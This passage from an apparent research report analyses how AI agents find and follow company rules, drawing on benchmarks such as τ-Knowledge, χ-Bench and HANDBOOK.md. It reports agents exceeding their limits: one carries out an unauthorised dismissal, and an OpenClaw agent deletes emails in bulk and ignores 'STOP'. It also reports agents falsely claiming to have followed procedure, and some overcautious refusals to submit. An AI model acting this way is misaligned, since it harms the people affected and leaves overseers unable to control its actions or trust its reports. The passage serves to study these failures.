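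The invented rule can help the search even when it is wrong. In one question, a newspaper prints true but private facts about a woman's birth, and she sues. GPT-3.5's draft correctly named the issue as "public disclosure of private facts" but suggested that truth might be a defence. The gold passage contains the same phrase and explains that truth is no defence. The draft is therefore a good search query, but the system should discard it after the search because it is a bad source for the answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the bar exam fell when it received these drafts in place of passages.

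For the refund case, a rewritten query might be "returns of opened goods, exceptions for earphones, definition of opened, and which section prevails". That would help retrieve clauses 1.4 and 9.2. Rewriting requires an extra model call for every case, and it works only if the model can guess what kinds of clause to expect.

### Following references between clauses

A clause that shares no words with the case may still be linked to one that does. Ju and Lee turned their Korean documents into a graph, with articles as points and citations as lines between them. RefWalk first finds 50 candidates by embedding search, then adds articles connected to them by a citation. A reranker scores the enlarged pool using three versions of the query, from the customer's exact words to an abstract summary of the topic and conditions.

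RefWalk keeps the best of an article's three ranks, whereas the usual method adds up $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ over all three. Suppose one article ranks 1st, 40th and 40th, and another ranks 10th every time. Adding puts the second article ahead (0.043 against 0.036), while RefWalk puts the first ahead because one query ranked it 1st. Keeping the best rank suits exceptions, which may match only one of the queries. It raised recall from 36% to 44% on questions with several steps or documents but no condition, though it did slightly worse than adding at the other question levels.

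Adding the citation links to embedding search with reranking raised the share of questions with a full set of articles from 39.0% to 43.3%, and the complete system reached 45.9%. The links helped much more than reranking had, but more than half the questions were still missing at least one article. On a comparison set of American health privacy rules, which have few layers, BM25 alone had a recall of 94%, so a company with a simple rulebook may not need a graph.

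Linked articles can also mislead the model. When Ju and Lee gave Qwen3.6-35B only the gold articles, it could not cite a wrong one. After they added articles that the gold ones were linked to, 18% of its citations were wrong.

The graph will miss some cross-references. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) extracted cross-references automatically from the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Nearly everything it extracted was a real reference, but it found only 84% of the references in the GDPR and 87% of those in the AI Act. For example, it missed a mention of "paragraphs 1 and 2" that didn't name the article.

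Definitions need their own links, because clause 6.3 uses the word "opened" without citing clause 1.4, which defines it. RefWalk's graph records which article defines a term, but its search follows only citations between documents. For the refund policy, a developer would have to add links from each defined term to its definition, and from each section to any precedence clause that names it.

### How a missing exception shows itself in an answer

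Suppose the search returns clause 4.1 but not 6.3. The agent replies that private customers have 30 days, that 20 days have passed, and that $80 is on its way. It quotes clause 4.1 accurately and invents nothing. A check that the retrieved text supports every statement would pass this answer, because the search didn't return clause 6.3, which contradicts it.

Deußer and colleagues found a similar weakness in the score that Gokhan and colleagues designed for ObliQA. The score is higher when the retrieved passages support an answer, when the answer doesn't contradict them and when it covers the obligations in them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.668 with the passages and 0.657 without them. The answers written without passages sounded plausible but misstated obligations and left out binding conditions. They scored well partly because vague statements contradict very little. Only the part of the score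 that measures coverage of obligations fell clearly, from 0.30 to 0.17. That part counts only obligations in the retrieved passages, so it doesn't fall when an answer omits an exception that the search never found.

In other cases the model makes something up to fill the gap. In Legal RAG Bench, the retrieved passages supported 96% of answers with the best embedding model and 87% with the worst. Butler and Butler count every unsupported answer as a hallucination, even if the search missed the right passage. A developer who reads only that label might replace the language model when the search system is at fault.

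Adding the missing clause to the prompt and running the case again directly tests whether the search caused the error. If the agent now offers $40 in store credit, it did. A program can also catch some gaps without knowing the right answer, by flagging any retrieved clause that uses a defined term or names another section when the definition or section isn't in the prompt. It would flag clause 6.3 if the definition of "opened" were missing, but it would not detect that 6.3 itself was missing, because clause 4.1 doesn't mention an exception.

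## Agents that search the rulebook themselves

A retriever that searches once, using only the customer's message, can't look for a clause whose relevance depends on another clause. An agent can, because it reads the results of one search before it decides on the next. Suppose the shop stores its refund policy as files, and the agent receives the request about the $80 earphones. A thorough search might go like this:

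1. The agent searches for "earphones" and finds clause 6.3, which gives store credit for opened earphones.
2. It can't tell whether an unused pair counts as opened, so it searches for "opened" and finds the definition in clause 1.4.
3. It searches for "refund" to see what else covers the case, and finds clauses 4.1 and 5.1.
4. Clauses 4.1 and 6.3 give different results, so it searches for "section 6" and finds clause 9.2, which settles the conflict.
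5. It has no undefined term, unread reference or unresolved conflict left, so it stops and offers $40 in store credit.

The queries in steps 2 and 4 come from the policy, not the customer. The decision to stop is the least certain part. Clause 4.1 contains no reference to its exceptions, so an agent that found it first would have to search for them without knowing whether any exist, and an empty result wouldn't prove that there are none.

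Agents mostly search in one of two ways. Some can repeatedly query a search tool, which returns the best-matching passages each time. Others have a terminal, where they type commands to list files, open them, or find every line that contains a certain word. Like keyword search, the command for finding words (grep) can't match paraphrases.

### Not looking, stopping early and guessing

This way of delivering a rulebook can fail in its own ways. An agent may refund the $80 without searching the rulebook, because shops usually accept returns after 20 days. It may stop early, after finding clauses 4.1 and 6.3 but before checking what "opened" means. Or it may guess what the customer meant. If someone who ordered earphones and a kettle asks to "return my order", an agent that assumes they mean the kettle will never search for the rule on earphones.

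All three cause search errors that a better search system wouldn't fix, because the agent never sent the query that would have found the clause.

### τ-Knowledge: a bank's rules in 698 documents

τ-Knowledge, published in March 2026, tests this kind of search in conversations with customers of an invented bank. Its 97 tasks require 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. Shi and colleagues first generated a structured table of products and their terms, then had language models turn it into articles, which helped to keep the facts consistent across documents. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each set of gold documents was complete and minimal. As in τ-bench, the grade depends on the final state of the database.

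The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are named only in the documents, and their names end in four digits, as in "close_bank_account_7392", so the agent can't guess them. If it misses the right document, it can't carry out the action. This makes missed documents easy to detect, but it also gives the agent a reason to search that many real agents lack. A shop's agent that already has a refund tool can issue a refund without reading the policy, so the banking tasks probably understate how often agents fail to search.

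In one task, a customer asks for four things in this order: close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account. Each request is reasonable on its own, but the bank's rules don't allow them in this order. The bank refuses business accounts to anyone with a closed account on record. It also requires customers to have held an account for 14 days before they open a savings account, and once the current account is closed, the customer's only remaining account is 12 days old. The agent has to find both rules before it closes anything, although the customer's first request gives it no reason to look for either.

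The table gives the share of successful runs for each way of delivering the documents. The search tool returned ten documents per query.

| Model | Gold documents | Embedding search (Qwen3) | Keyword search (BM25) | Terminal | Everything in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 24.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% | – |
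| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 19.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 17.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 8.8% |

Shi and colleagues report average success rates of 32% when agents are given the gold documents, about 17% with either kind of search, and 19% with the terminal, although the figures in their terminal column average 20%. With no documents, the four models they tried succeeded in at most 2.3% of runs, so the tasks can't be solved from general knowledge.

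Even with the gold documents, the models failed about two thirds of the time, and none of those failures can be search errors. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 33% of runs with the gold documents but only 12% with the whole collection in its prompt, so adding the other documents lowered its success rate considerably. It is unclear whether they did this by resembling the gold documents or just by making the prompt longer, because no run used neutral filler. Searching recovered more than half of the loss, even though the agent often missed documents it needed.

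The choice of search system made little difference to the agents, although a better embedding model greatly improved the answers in the single-query tests. Agents made up for weaker search by searching more often, making 11.4 queries per task with BM25 and about 10 with embedding search. Adding a reranker or returning 20 documents instead of 10 had no clear effect on success. Shi and colleagues expect the search system to matter more where an agent can search only once or a few times.

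On average, the terminal's advantage was small but statistically significant. It depended on the model, and GPT-4o did worse with the terminal (5.2%) than with keyword search (9.0%). Shi and colleagues also let agents write files to take notes on what they had read. GPT-5.2 never took notes, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro occasionally wrote a summary but never consulted it again.

### Documents found and errors made

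Document recall is the share of gold documents that appeared in the model's context during the run. With the Qwen3 search, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 58% recall with about nine searches per task, while GPT-5.2 with high reasoning reached 45% with about 17. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 searched four times per task and reached 31%.

Claude found more of the gold documents and did better when it had all of them, but GPT-5.2 succeeded more often when both had to search. GPT-5.2 may have seen the full gold set in more runs. Average recall doesn't show how often that happened, and the paper doesn't report it. Claude may also have been more easily distracted by the irrelevant documents its searches returned.

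To classify the failures, the researchers had language models explain each failed run and grouped the explanations. They describe four groups:

| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient search and unfounded assumptions | 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. The agent considers only credit cards, although other accounts have referral bonuses too. |
| Products that depend on one another | 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a promotional bonus, although another account pays more without one. |
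| Wrong order of actions | 5% | The bank rejects credit limit increases while a dispute is pending, but the agent handles the two requests in the order the customer made them. |
| Too much trust in the customer | 4% | A customer claims that the bank has approved all their disputes. The agent pays the credits without checking. |

Only the first group is mainly about search, and it includes both poor queries and cases where the agent failed to ask the customer a question. The wrong order of actions could come from a search error or a selection error, depending on whether the agent had seen the rule on pending disputes. The four groups cover less than half of the failures, so they don't show how common search errors are overall.

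### Which tasks an agent solves every time

GPT-5.2 with the Qwen3 search had a pass^1 of 24.7%. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its pass^4 would be

$$0.247^4 \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4%. The actual figure was 13.4%, so its successes cluster in the same tasks. With four runs per task, the published values of pass^1 to pass^4 fit only one distribution of successes over the 97 tasks:

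| Successful runs out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks expected if all were equally hard | 31 | 41 | 20 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Actual tasks | 57 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Thirteen tasks account for 52 of the 96 successful runs, and the agent failed every run of 57 tasks. So a customer's chance of a correct result depends mostly on what they ask for.

By contrast, when GPT-5.2 had the whole collection in its prompt, it rarely solved the same task twice. Its pass^2 was 2.2%, compared with 17.0% when it used the Qwen3 search. The 2.2% is close to the 1.4% expected if all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent.

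### χ-Bench: which policies the agent opened

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to American health insurance, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. The handbook is a large skill, whose main file works as a table of contents. The 75 tasks are divided equally among three kinds of work:

- **Requests.** Clinic staff ask an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.
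- **Reviews.** The insurer's staff decide on such requests.
- **Care management.** A nurse contacts a patient, asks for consent to join a support programme and writes a care plan.

The researchers ran 30 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task. To count as a success, a run must pass both automatic checks of the records and a review by a judge model. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, succeeded in 28.0% of runs and passed 18.7% of tasks all three times (pass^3). When a judge model from another developer graded the same runs, the success rate was 21.8%. A healthcare worker who attempted 15 of the tasks completed 13, so at least those are feasible.

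Chen and colleagues also measured what share of the policies cited in the expected solution the agent opened or searched in each run. The average was 29.3%, but the published results imply about 64% in care management, 22% in reviews and under 2% in requests. The figure for requests is so low partly because the expected solutions there identify policies by codes in a decision tree, which agents rarely call up, so the overall average exaggerates how much agents neglected the handbook.

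The researchers then compared types of failure. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the share expected if only the kind of work mattered, not the type of failure.

| Type of failure | Failed runs | Policies opened | Expected from the kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded something that the case contradicts or doesn't support | 48 | 66.4% | 50% |
| Had the relevant facts but misjudged the case | 2,083 | 44.0% | 38% |
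| Left out a required step | 1,373 | 24.9% | 26% |
| Timed out, went in circles or gave up | 921 | 22.6% | 26% |
| Misread a policy's criteria | 778 | 18.5% | 18% |
| Used a tool wrongly | 627 | 14.0% | 26% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that misread criteria had typically skipped the policy, while agents that misjudged a case had often read the policy but applied it wrongly. If so, many errors that look like misinterpretation would be search errors, and a developer should improve the search before rewording the policy.

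The last column weakens this conclusion. Half of the misjudged cases come from care management, where agents opened most of the policies, but only 15% of the misread criteria do. That difference alone would produce most of the gap between 44.0% and 18.5%. In runs where agents misread criteria, they opened about as many policies as in other failed runs in the same kinds of work. Showing that skipping a policy leads to misreading it would require comparing runs of the same task.

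Within each kind of work, successful runs opened more of the listed policies than failed ones. In care management, for example, they opened 82.3%, compared with 62.9% in failed runs. Across all kinds of work combined, successful runs opened slightly fewer, 27.6% against 29.5%, because agents read the most in care management but had the fewest successes there.

Across the 30 combinations, those that opened more policies also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.77, but this may be because better models do both. Removing documents is a more direct test. Without the part of the handbook on procedures, GPT-5.5's success rate on reviews fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing the medical library barely changed the rate.

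An agent can also search for too long. On requests, GPT-5.5 did somewhat better with neither part of the handbook than with only one. Chen and colleagues explain that with one part left, the agent kept checking and then refused to submit when it was uncertain. Across all combinations, nearly half of the runs that timed out, went in circles or gave up had reached the 30-minute limit.

The care management scores need particular caution because the handbook and the grading seem to conflict. In 15 of these 25 tasks, the patient initially refuses to join. When discussing one failed run, the researchers cite a handbook rule that allows limited clarification of the facts but otherwise treats the first clear refusal as final. Yet a run passes only if the patient eventually agrees to enrol. An agent that follows this rule and accepts the refusal therefore fails, which may help explain why agents read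 so much but passed so few of these tasks.

### Newer models on the banking tasks

Scores on τ-Knowledge have risen since March. In May 2026, Sierra, the company behind the test, reported results for 11 newer set-ups that could use keyword search, embedding search and a terminal together. GPT-5.5 led with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. The best pass^4 in March was 13.4%, so reliability on this measure improved by about half. Sierra reports that it more than doubled because it uses a baseline of 9.3%, the pass^4 of the March set-up with the highest pass^1.

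At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%) led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a public results table from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. They are effectively tied, since one task out of 97 is worth about one point. Grok's score dates from August. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its overall index with a broader test of office work, so the table may not include the newest models.

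These agents have to find the documents themselves, yet they score higher than any model in the March paper did when given the gold documents. Better search alone is unlikely to explain that, so models have probably also become better at applying the rules. Some of the rise may come from corrections to the test. According to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running the test, the current release includes more than 75 corrections to airline, shop and banking tasks. Without new runs on the gold documents, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 49% is due to search.

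Sierra also read thousands of transcripts to see what the better agents did differently. Strong agents searched again when the customer said something new, while weak ones relied on what they had found at the start. For example, when a customer grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the procedure for handing the conversation to a colleague.

The better agents also wrote more precise queries. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. One GPT-5.5 query, "transfer reason codes customer frustrated demands human medical emergency", combined the customer's situation with the kind of entry an internal document would contain. Many other models found the right procedure but then did something the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the request was only for a replacement card. Sierra does not report how often these patterns occurred, so they are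 most useful as things to look for in one's own transcripts.

### The price of further searching

Every search makes the customer wait and adds text that the model has to process. The table compares the terminal with embedding search, this time using OpenAI's embeddings, for three of the models in the March paper. The last column shows the cost per task divided by the success rate.

| Model and method | Cost per task | Time per task | Success | Cost per success |
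|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, embedding search | $1.00 | 19 min | 23.5% | $4.26 |
| GPT-5.2, terminal | $2.15 | 26 min | 25.5% | $8.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, embedding search | $3.42 | 2.7 min | 18.3% | $18.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, terminal | $4.36 | 3.0 min | 24.7% | $17.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, embedding search | $0.29 | 2.5 min | 18.6% | $1.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, terminal | $0.38 | 5.3 min | 20.6% | $1.84 |

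Cost per success ignores the damage that a wrong decision does. If the more thorough method costs $\Delta c$ more per task and raises the success rate by $\Delta p$, it pays for itself once an average failure costs more than

$$L = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta p}$$

For Claude, the terminal raises the cost per task by $0.94 and the success rate by 6.4 percentage points, so it is worth using if a failure costs the bank more than about $15. The threshold is about $4 for Gemini and about $56 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 threshold is very uncertain because the model's two-point gain amounts to eight more successes in 388 runs.

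The delay may matter more than the cost. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 typically took three minutes to reply to each message, compared with 21 seconds for Claude. Few customers would wait three minutes in a live chat, although that would be fine for a claim that the company answers by email. The times also depend on how fast each provider's servers were. GPT-5.5 halved the number of searches, which suggests that more accuracy doesn't always require more searching.

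A more expensive model isn't always better. In χ-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 26.2% of runs at $1.30 each, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 28.0% at $6.47 each. With only 75 tasks, the difference in pass rate could easily be chance.

Handling many cases in one session might also reduce reading, since the agent would read each policy only once. Chen and colleagues gave two agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all 25 tasks of one kind together. The agents had passed 20.9% and 24.4% of runs, respectively, when they took the tasks one at a time. In shared sessions, their average pass rate fell to 3.8%. They typically had 21 cases open at once and finished few of them.

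### Reading the search log

A developer can often see where a search failed by comparing the agent's log with the gold rules of the case:

| What the log shows before the decision | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| No query, and no file opened | Not looking |
| Queries about a different product or request | Guessing what the customer meant |
| Relevant queries that didn't return the clause | Wording of the query, or the search system |
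| Some gold rules, but no query about their terms or references | Stopping early |
| All the gold rules | Selection, interpretation or execution |

The log should record the text the model received, because a file name doesn't show which parts of the file that text included. An agent might open only the first 20 lines of a document, and grep might return the line that grants a refund without the condition on the next line.

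Text that the agent has found may also drop out of its context window before it decides. When a conversation in τ-Knowledge outgrew the window, the software deleted the oldest quarter of the search results and left a note that the agent could repeat the search. This happened only with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, in 1 to 3% of its runs, but it would be more common in longer conversations. If the agent doesn't look up a deleted clause again, that should count as a search error.

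## Rules that are found and then not followed during long tasks

An agent may read clause 6.3 of a refund policy, which covers store credit, at the start of a task and then issue the credit 30 tool calls later. In between, it reads order records and answers messages, one of which may ask for something the clause forbids. The agent has to apply the clause when it issues the credit and give it priority over the request.

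### HANDBOOK.md: office work under a long handbook

HANDBOOK.md tests both finding rules and following them. It was published in June 2026 by Surge AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Surge AI has a possible conflict of interest, because its blog describes several projects for Anthropic, whose models score highest. However, programs do all the grading, and anyone can rerun the tasks.

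The 65 tasks take place in ten invented companies and cover finance, HR, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each gives the agent a folder of files, and nearly all also provide simulated email, chat and other office services. The request is short, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook, and the agent has to open the handbook itself. Experts from each field wrote ten handbooks based on real policies. For every task, the builders changed rules in one of them, such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a laboratory result stays valid, so that an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before. An average run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

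The 824 checks inspect the files and services at the end of a run. Of these, 592 require an outcome and 232 forbid one. In one task, the agent must add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events. The checks require the three interviews to be at the right times and the calendar to hold exactly 286 events. A run succeeds only if it passes every check, so a single extra appointment fails it.

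The handbook doesn't always take precedence. In the same task, an email from the handbook's author changes the interview procedure, and the request includes an instruction to follow the email where it conflicts with the handbook. In other tasks, someone without such authority asks for something the handbook forbids. The agent has to work out who is allowed to change or waive a rule.

Panavas and colleagues ran 20 models in 30 configurations, four times on each task. The table shows the leading results in July and the top of Surge AI's public ranking in November, all at high or maximum reasoning effort.

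| Model | Ranking | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 23.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | 36.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November | 36.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | November | 44.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November | 52.3% |

The November figures come from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* results page, which also covers HANDBOOK.md. In August, Surge AI still gave 36.2% as the best score, so the record rose by 16 points in about three months. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the tasks and their checks have been public since June, so a developer could have trained on them.

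HANDBOOK.md has no gold-rule condition, so the scores don't show how many failures come from missing a clause and how many from not following it. Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and report that the agents had usually found the handbook, quoted it and cited sections of it, but an agent can do all this and still miss a clause in a 100-page handbook. The researchers describe four recurring patterns of failure but don't count how often each occurs.

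### A dismissal, an expense and a laboratory result

In one task, the agent is an HR assistant at an invented university. The vice-president of administration emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook forbids starting a dismissal without written authorisation from the HR director or the employee relations specialist, and neither has given it, so the agent should hold the case. Surge AI reports that GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three runs it describes. The agent filed the ticket, ordered IT to revoke the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In one run, the agent searched for the written authorisation and found none, but still went ahead with the dismissal.

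In that run the agent had found and considered the clause, which rules out search and selection errors. If it understood that the order did not satisfy the clause, acting on the order was an execution error. But the email also named two people as "present for the conversation", and if the agent took their presence for authorisation, it misread the clause. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the model only the clause and the email and asking whether the dismissal may proceed. In the other two runs, the agent may never have considered the clause, which would make them selection errors.

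"Execution error" here covers both getting a sum wrong in a tax case and obeying a vice-president instead of the rule, and a calculator can prevent only the wrong sum.

A finance task requires a manager's approval, posted in a particular chat channel, for any unexplained item above $5,000. One $7,500 item has an approval message, but the analyst who incurred the expense posted it. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the message and looked up five user profiles to see who had written it. In its reasoning, it first considered that the account might belong to the junior analyst, but then decided it was the finance controller's and cleared the item. It then told the real controller that every item above $5,000 had documented approval.

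Opus had the right clause and read it correctly, but it got a fact wrong. Execution error is the closest of the four labels, though none of them covers mistakes about the facts of a case. The quoted reasoning suggests that the agent altered the result of its check and then acted on the altered version, whereas Panavas and colleagues present the agent as ignoring the result. The difference affects the fix, because looking up the profile again just before clearing the item could have caught an altered fact but wouldn't help an agent that disregards what it finds.

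The laboratory case is harder to classify. An agent at a pharmacy prepares a request for an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The handbook requires laboratory results collected within the past six months and tells the agent to hold the request if they are older. The task takes place on March 30, 2026, and the result on file dates from September 29, 2025, so it is one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without ever opening the file, which has the date in its name.

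This was a selection error if the clause was in view and the agent never considered it, or an execution error if the agent remembered the clause but assumed that the result was recent enough. It could also have been an interpretation error. The two dates are 182 days apart, slightly less than half a year, so an agent that counted days could have read the date in the file name and judged the result valid. Rerunning the task with a nine-month-old result would rule out this explanation if the agent still sent the request. Skipped lookups also caused most of the failed checks in MANTRA, so such cases are probably not rare.

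### Reports that claim compliance

Panavas and colleagues found that at the end of nearly every failed run, the agent claimed to have followed the procedure, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini reported that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure", and GPT-5.5 described the dismissal as the completion of required actions.

A false report comes after the decision, so it is not a fifth way to miss or misapply a rule. False reports can also have different causes. Opus's message to the controller followed from its mistake about who owned the account, whereas Gemini reported a check it had not made. A supervisor who read only the two reports would find no sign of either problem.

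An agent's closing summary is therefore poor evidence of which rules it used. The log of tool calls is better evidence because it shows whether the agent opened the laboratory file. But the log can't show everything. Opus did look up the profiles, and only its reasoning showed what went wrong afterwards.

### Allowing one failed check

A task in HANDBOOK.md has about 13 checks on average. An agent that passed each check 89% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 13 in 22% of runs.

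Panavas and colleagues therefore also report how many runs failed at most one check. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | No failed check | At most one | Failed runs that missed only one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9% | about 46% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default effort | 18.9% | about 41% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% | 13% |

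GPT-5.5 and Opus at maximum effort score equally well under strict grading, but Opus came much closer to success when it failed. If failed checks were independent, as in the calculation above, 57% of runs would have at most one. Both models had a smaller share of such runs, so their failed checks tend to occur in the same runs.

A single mistake can still cause several failed checks. In the laboratory case, sending the request broke the ban on emailing the insurer, and the agent also failed to log a hold and alert colleagues. The lenient score, which allows one failed check, would count that run as a failure. Conversely, an agent that dismisses someone without authorisation could in principle fail only one check, and the lenient score would count that run as a success.

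Strict grading is a fair measure of how often the agent could have done the job with no one checking. It exaggerates the problem if someone reads 36.2% as the share of rules that the best agent followed, and it is harsh for work that a person will review, because a reviewer can correct a wrong subject line in seconds. Panavas and colleagues argue that the missed check is often an approval or a hold, which matters more than presentation. They give no count to support this, and they report no score for human employees, who also miss clauses in long handbooks.

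Results would be more informative if developers separately reported the share of runs in which the agent did something forbidden and the share in which it left something undone. Seven of the 65 tasks have no checks for forbidden actions, so they would count only towards the second figure.

### The effect of more reasoning

Developers can set how long many models reason before acting. Panavas and colleagues ran ten models at two settings each. With more reasoning, scores rose by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5's score did not change, and GLM 5.2's fell by 2.7 points.

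The researchers suggest that reasoning helps when the agent has failed to draw a conclusion from what it has read, but not when it has failed to read something. That is plausible, since an agent can't work out what a file says without opening it. Reasoning can also lead an agent away from a correct conclusion, as it did when Opus considered the $7,500 item. In the dismissal case, GPT-5.5 went ahead even at its highest reasoning setting.

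The scores are weak evidence that models differ in this way. Each configuration had 260 runs, so a 3-point gain is about eight runs, which could easily be chance. Across the ten models, seven scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell, with an average gain of 1.2 points. More reasoning probably helps a little in general, but these results can't show which models benefit.

### Whether rules fade as the text grows

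Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook's influence on an agent "decays with distance" as more steps and messages follow it. Their test can't confirm this, because they didn't vary the distance. Gamage (2026) varied it in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Twelve models investigated a simulated software fault, and in the second turn they read a file with eight rules about the form of their replies. Three rules required things, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited things, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed account of the fault.

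Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of these accounts at turn 5 but in only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with results for each rule showed a similar pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. In these runs, Gamage had also added about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant tool descriptions. The amount of text predicted failures, and once Gamage controlled for it, the number of turns made no clear difference.

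Gamage attributes the pattern to the model's attention being spread more thinly as the text grows. Another possible reason compliance fell only for the prohibitions is that a model that includes the incident number in every reply gives itself a new example each time, while nothing in the conversation reminds it to avoid bullet points. The final request also invites a long, structured answer, for which bullet points are the natural choice. Results for a formatting rule are also weak evidence about a rule on money. Gamage notes that nobody has yet tested whether compliance with more meaningful rules falls at the same rate.

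If an agent stops following some rules before others, simple monitoring could miss it. For example, a shop might require its agent to quote the order number in every reply and forbid it to give refunds on opened earphones. The order number is easy to check automatically, but the agent could keep quoting it after it had started breaking the refund rule.

### Rules lost when software summarises the history

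HANDBOOK.md's runs were too short to fill the context window, so the agents' software never had to shorten the history. In longer tasks it often does. Many systems pause the agent, have a language model summarise everything so far and replace the original text with the summary, a step called compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that this is now routine and that systems do it well before the window is full. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the summary keeps what the summarising model judges important at that moment, which may not be what the agent needs later. The model can easily leave out a rule that doesn't apply to the current step.

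In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described how an agent lost an instruction she had given it. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction when that happened. It began deleting emails in bulk, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that it had deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that it had deleted hundreds of emails.

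If Yue's explanation is right, this was a search error, because the instruction was no longer in the text the model could see. But the explanation comes from Yue alone, and she was not certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the instructions to be proactive that she could find, and wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Either the software didn't pass these messages on in time, or the model received them and continued anyway.

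In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured this kind of loss under controlled conditions. In each of nine scenarios, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, early in a session. It then works through harmless tasks until someone asks for something the rule forbids. Chen compared runs with the full history, runs in which a summary replaced it, and runs in which the agent never received the rule. The table gives the share of 27 runs in which each model did what the rule forbids.

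| Model | No rule given | Full history | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model in Chen's tests broke a rule while the full history was in view. Chen's histories were shorter than Gamage's, and the rules concerned actions rather than formatting, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

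Agents appear to break the rule because it is missing from the summary, not because of some other effect of summarising. Chen had three judge models examine 81 of the summaries. No agent broke the rule when its summary had kept it (18 summaries), but 40% did when the summary had lost it (63 summaries). Chen also wrote a summary for GLM-5.1 without the rule, and the agent broke the rule in 60% of runs. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero.

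Each model summarised its own history, so GLM-5.1's perfect score in the table reflects its summaries. On the five company-specific rules, GLM-5.1's violation rate was 7% with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each figure rests on 15 runs, but the differences are large. Changing only the model that writes the summaries may change how well an agent follows its rules.

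Summarising raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules such as the spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules such as the ban on disclosing someone's social security number. Models tend to refuse requests that would break the safety rules even when no rule is given. They don't learn from training that this shop gives store credit for opened earphones, so its refund policy is one of the more vulnerable rules.

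The 30% average depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Production systems may allow longer summaries, but they may also summarise the same session several times. In Chen's test, violations reached 78% after four rounds of summarising.

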